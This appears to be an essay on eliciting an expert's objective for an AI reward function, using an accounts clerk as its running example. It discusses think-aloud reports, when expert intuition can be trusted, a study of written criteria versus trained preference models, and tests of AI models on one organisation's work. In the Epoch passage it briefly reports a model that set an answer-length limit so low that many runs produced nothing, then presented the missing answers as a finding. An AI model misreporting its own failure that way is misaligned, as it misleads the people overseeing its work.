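Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that people asked afterwards why they did something must often construct an answer, whereas people who think aloud while working only have to say what they are already attending to. They predicted that thinking aloud would not change performance, but that having to explain would, because it would make people think about things they otherwise wouldn't.

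Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested whether talking during a task changes how well people do it. They combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked during a task with people who did it in silence. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance, with a correlation of −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. People performed better when they described or explained what they were doing. Both kinds of talking tended to slow them down.

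A clerk who has to justify every payment may check invoices more carefully than usual, and the developer will then record better work than she normally does. That may be welcome if the aim is a good policy, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know her usual policy. PARI interviews, in which an expert gives a reason for each test, probably have this effect. A developer could check for it by comparing how often the clerk holds invoices when she works in silence, when she thinks aloud, and when she explains her decisions.

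Unchanged performance doesn't show that the words are complete, however. If an invoice simply looks wrong to the clerk, thinking aloud won't reveal why.

### When the expertise is not real

An expert can accurately describe a judgement that is still poor. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the failures of intuition, and Klein had spent much of his studying its successes. They expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that some cues reliably indicate what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

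Fire commanders and neonatal nurses meet both conditions fairly well. A building about to collapse or an infant about to fall ill probably gives some early sign, and the result soon follows. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Long-term political forecasters don't meet it either, and Philip Tetlock found that highly educated specialists were no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

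The expert's confidence is a poor substitute for checking these conditions, because a hunch based on skill feels the same as one based on a misleading shortcut. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate.

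An expert's skill also varies between tasks in the same job, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, can be good with hard figures such as the money customers owe and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. The accounts clerk's skill could easily be just as uneven. If she pays a duplicate invoice, she will soon see it in her own bank statements. But if she holds an invoice because the caller sounded wrong, and he never rings back, she may count that as a fraud prevented even if he was a real supplier who gave up. She also learns nothing from a fraud she pays without anyone noticing. After ten years of this, she could be very confident in her judgment of callers' voices and still be bad at it.

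In some settings, experts get feedback that misleads them, which is worse than getting none. An early twentieth-century physician believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected the patients. An algorithm trained on his ward's records would have scored his predictions as highly accurate.

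Inverse reinforcement learning can also record an expert's poor judgement as a preference. Baseball scouts used to give too much weight to how a player looked and too little to what he contributed. If the algorithm assumed the scouts were choosing well, it would infer that their clubs valued good looks. An interview would help, because any scout would say he wanted to win games. So an expert with little skill can still be a good source on the goal, though a poor one on how to reach it.

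Researchers in naturalistic decision-making usually choose which experts to interview by their reputation among colleagues. This works where colleagues can see results and judge, for example, that a fire would have spread less under a different captain. Where feedback is poor, colleagues have no better evidence than the expert does, and may nominate whoever sounds most certain.

### Written criteria against a trained model

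Sometimes people's judgements agree but nobody can say what they have in common. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of this agreement written criteria can reproduce. They assembled 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements from coding, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements were not ratings made for the study but past events, such as a conference accepting a paper, an editor putting an article on the home page, or readers upvoting a joke. The researchers turned them into 42 tasks of predicting which texts people had favoured.

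One study compared three kinds of predictor of people's judgements of texts. The first used only programs, which might count how many failing software tests a proposed change repairs. The second added written criteria, such as whether a story's rhythm holds up when read aloud, and used a language model to score each text against them. The third was a language model trained directly on the texts and judgements, with the criterion scores as an additional input. The *articulability gap* is the part of people's shared judgements that the trained model predicts but the programs and written criteria do not.

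The measure is the chance that a predictor ranks a favoured text above one that was not favoured, so 0.5 is guesswork. For upvotes on a Reddit forum for short stories, the written criteria scored 0.665 and the trained model 0.792. The share of the predictable preference that the criteria capture is then

(0.665 − 0.5) ÷ (0.792 − 0.5) = 57 per cent

and the gap is the other 43 per cent. Gaps appeared in all seven domains:

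| Domain | Predictable preference that written criteria miss |
|---|---|
| Academic peer review and fiction | 34–39% |
| Humour | About 15% for joke upvotes |
| Coding | 15% or less overall, but 8–28% on individual tasks |
| Mathematics | 15% or less overall, but 8–26% on individual tasks |
| Journalism and law | 15% or less overall |

The low figure for humour surprised the researchers, who had expected jokes to be among the hardest things to explain. Criteria such as misdirection worked quite well when a language model applied them, but programs captured only about a third of what the written criteria could.

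### Could better criteria close the gap?

An obvious objection is that Spangher and colleagues just hadn't found the right criteria. They used four automatic search methods, then estimated how much the search had missed with a technique that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen:

value of undiscovered criteria ≤ *G* × *μ* / (1 − *μ*)

*G* is how much the latest round of searching raised the score, and *μ* is the proportion of that round's proposals that were new. If the latest round raised the score by 0.004 and a fifth of its proposals were new, the undiscovered criteria would add at most 0.001. In the short-story task, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the estimated ceiling was 0.668.

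The formula assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first. The researchers tested the formula by cutting past searches short at 30 points, and in every case the later rounds had added no more than it allowed. But the estimate would miss an important criterion that none of the search methods tends to propose. The study's criteria came from language models and from a collection of existing rubrics, professional guidance and community rules, and no domain expert wrote any for it. Interviewing experienced fiction editors about particular stories, as Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed the nurses, might have produced criteria that the automatic search could not.

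Better wording and better language models for scoring made only small differences, and more elaborate ways of combining the scores made no difference. The researchers also checked for the opposite error, that the trained model was exploiting clues unrelated to quality, such as the time of day someone posted a story. In the short-story task, removing or correcting for these clues lowered the trained model's score by about 0.05, but a gap of at least 34 per cent remained.

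Two people then read 50 texts from each task that the trained model rated highly but the model applying the written criteria did not. They most often noticed clear writing, a twist or surprise, and novelty, but found it hard to describe these qualities further. Novelty depends on what else people have read, and the trained model had seen thousands of competing texts, while the model applying the criteria saw one at a time. Some of the gap may therefore come from missing context rather than from standards that are hard to put into words.

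The gap also depended on who was judging. Written criteria captured the largest share of the predictable preference where editors or juries had picked a few winners, and the smallest where crowds had voted. For academic papers, the share was 64 per cent for prizes, 61 per cent for acceptance and 58 per cent for citations. There was no gap for lists of the best fiction stories. Across 28 tasks, the gap tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision (correlation 0.46).

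This is mildly encouraging for a developer who wants one expert's objective, because much of what is hard to put into words here seems to belong to large groups. Spangher and colleagues connect this knowledge with the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, the norms that a group shares and keeps changing too quickly to write down. But they had separate data on individual judges only for peer review, so a developer can't use these percentages to estimate how much of the clerk's own standards an interview would miss.

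### Choosing by the stated criteria

The gap affects which text a system picks. In some tasks, people had chosen between competing texts, such as several answers to one question, so the researchers could compare each predictor's choice with the people's choice. When the trained model and the predictor based on written criteria disagreed about which paper would be most cited, the trained model was right 4.4 times as often. When they disagreed about which answer would be accepted on a mathematics forum, the trained model was right 1.4 times as often.

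Spangher and colleagues also tested what happens when a system selects its own output by written criteria. For each prompt, they had three language models write 18 responses, added some written by people, and ranked them all with both predictors. On average, the trained model's top-ranked response came at about the 70th percentile of the criteria-based ranking. The top response by the criteria came at only about the 60th percentile of the trained model's ranking, where a random pick would average the 50th. Selecting by the stated criteria therefore lost more of the unstated preference than selecting by the unstated preference lost of the stated criteria.

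For one prompt about a necromancer, the top-ranked piece under the written criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice. Half of it was dialogue, and it had full marks for escalation and payoff but none for voice. The trained model's top-ranked piece was a first-person account with no dialogue, which had full marks for voice but none for escalation or payoff. Each piece came about tenth out of 22 in the other ranking.

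This is weaker evidence than the results for citations and accepted answers, because no people judged the generated responses. The trained model's predictions replaced human judgments, and both predictors might be wrong. The model also received the criterion scores during training, so it is not surprising that the responses it rated highest did fairly well on them. The researchers only selected from finished responses. Training a model to score highly on the criteria might cause a larger or different loss.

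They claim only that the other explanations they tested don't account for the gap, not that they have shown it to be tacit knowledge as a person holds it. They also don't claim that a trained model captures everything people know tacitly. Their data are imperfect records of preference, since citations partly measure attention and a project may reject good code that doesn't suit its plans. They trained each full model only once, so the small gaps in small data sets are uncertain.

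Adding rules may not be the best way to close a gap, even a real one. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60 per cent of the time. Reviewing one another's work reduced their disagreement, but adding rules did not. A developer could similarly train a reward function on many judgements and keep the written criteria as a check. That reward function would be hard to read, like the model Bridgewater trained on its experts' data, and someone would still have to make sure that it hadn't learned to rely on the time of day.

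### Learning from outcomes instead

Because experts can misreport what they do, overrate themselves or fail to put what they know into words, perhaps a system should learn from results instead of from experts. David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems will increasingly learn from the consequences of their own actions, and that human data alone can't take them much beyond what people already know. The standard example is Go, which DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned in 2017 without any human games to copy. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

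Older evidence from ordinary professions also supports this view. Kahneman and Klein describe a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared human judgement with statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63, the two did equally well in 65, and people did better in only 8. Formulas have largely replaced loan officers' judgement about who will repay, and the decisions are faster and less affected by the applicant's race or sex. The formulas' main advantages are that they can detect weak cues and use them consistently.

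But a formula of this kind needs a reliable measure of success, many similar cases, a suitable list of variables, and conditions that don't change much. Go meets all four requirements, and the clerk's work probably does for duplicate payments. It doesn't for sanctioned companies, because there are no cases, and nobody would want a system to get some by paying those companies.

Often the outcome is visible for only some decisions. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. A decision can also cause the outcome that seems to confirm it, as the physician's did. And some results arrive too late to learn from. A badly drafted contract may do no harm until the parties have a dispute ten years later.

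In other work, only people's judgement determines whether the result is good. This is true of short stories and, in part, of mathematical explanations. In the data that Spangher and colleagues collected, automatic checks of correctness were hardly better than guessing at predicting which answer the person who asked a mathematics question would accept, scoring at most 0.55. Written criteria, such as whether the argument was clear, scored about 0.65. Presumably most of the competing answers were correct, and people wanted one they could follow.

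Even when outcomes are easy to measure, somebody has to decide which ones count. A system trained only to reduce money lost to fraud would do best by paying nobody. If the developer adds a penalty for annoying suppliers, choosing its size means making the same trade-off between goodwill and expected loss that the clerk's records left open. Learning from outcomes can replace demonstrations of how to do the job, and may find better methods than any expert knows, but the developer still needs a source for the objective.

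### One organisation's standards

Recent tests show that models can perform differently when success is easy to define than when it depends on an employer's standards. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90 per cent of runs at its base difficulty. Their research group, Epoch AI, also gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and planning experiments. Each model had about as much context as a new employee and one attempt at each task.

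In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models met 65 per cent of the points on which Epoch would assess an employee. Models did better on clearly defined tasks such as data analysis than on those that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the two that led Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, and none met the employee standard.

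These results don't establish whether the models fell short because they lacked Epoch's unwritten standards. The scores came from rubrics, so the models missed standards that somebody had put into words. Some of their errors would count as errors anywhere. In a pilot experiment, one model set such a low limit on the length of answers that 22 per cent of runs produced no answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing.

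Another model received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still made a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. This looks more like a failure to infer a standard from demonstrations, though a model that knew the standard but couldn't judge its own layout would also make a cluttered chart. Epoch could distinguish these explanations by giving a model the rubric beforehand and by asking it to choose between two finished charts. If the model chose the simple chart but couldn't make one, it would be missing skill rather than knowledge of the standard.

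Results like these can also become outdated quickly. Hong and colleagues had to remove a basic chart-making task from the set because one model now makes an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step.

### Testing an elicited objective

The most direct test of an elicited objective is whether it predicts the expert's decisions in cases not used to elicit it. The developer needs to know how much agreement to expect. Suppose the clerk departs from her usual policy at random on one invoice in ten. If she sees the same invoices twice without realising it, she will agree with herself on 82 per cent of them (0.9² + 0.1²). A perfect copy of her usual policy would agree with her on 90 per cent. So a score of 88 per cent would be excellent, and one of 97 per cent would suggest a fault in the test.

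Some of the remaining disagreement may be the expert's error. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who used personality-test scores to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, then tested the formula and the clinician on new cases. As Kahneman and Klein recount, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, and the only plausible explanation is that the clinicians were inconsistent. If the clerk's usual policy is right for 80 per cent of invoices, her random departures from it would reduce her accuracy to 74 per cent, and a formula that copied only the policy would be more accurate than she is. Where reliable outcomes exist, a developer should check both the expert and the model against them.

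Ordinary cases make the test too easy. The policy that never ordered a blood test still matched most of the nurse's decisions. A better test uses cases where rival objectives would lead to different actions, such as a large invoice that the clerk has already verified in a month when cash is short. If she acts on her real objective nine times out of ten, and her choices in three independent cases all fit fraud checks, the odds of that explanation would be multiplied by 729.

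The developer can use the same approach to compare the clerk's stated weights with her fitted ones. The developer finds new invoices for which the two sets of weights predict different decisions, and checks which set predicts what she does at her normal speed. Later, the developer gives her the same invoices with plenty of time and asks her to explain each decision. If she follows the fitted weights at normal speed and the stated ones on reflection, the fitted weights probably describe a habit that she would want a system to avoid. Explaining decisions tends to change how people make them, which is useful here because the developer wants to see her considered judgement.

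Predicting the clerk's decisions is still not enough to show what she wants, for the reasons Hoffman gave in 1960, so the developer should also check what a system does when it pursues the written objective. A planning program can search for the actions that score highest under the objective in altered conditions and show them to the clerk. Such a test would have exposed the reward for pushing a jammed door. A model trained on her past decisions can provide more cases to show her. Where its ranking differs sharply from the written objective's, either the objective omits something or the model has learned something irrelevant, and she may be able to say which.

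The expert's approval of a written objective is weaker evidence than it seems because of choice blindness, in which people often fail to notice that their own stated choices have been altered. To test how reliably she notices errors, the developer could put five deliberate ones into a 40-statement summary, such as a threshold of $2,000 where she had said $1,000, and tell her about them afterwards. If she corrects only one of the five, her acceptance of the other 35 statements is weak evidence that they are correct.

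The clerk can also help look for limits that have never come up. In Klein's *premortem*, people imagine that their plan has ended in disaster and take two minutes to write down why. Kahneman and Klein recommend it for reducing overconfidence about projects, and it could be adapted to a reward function. The developer would tell the clerk to imagine that the system has just made a payment that will put the company in court, and ask her who received it. Unlike asking whether she checks the sanctions list, this question doesn't suggest the answer.
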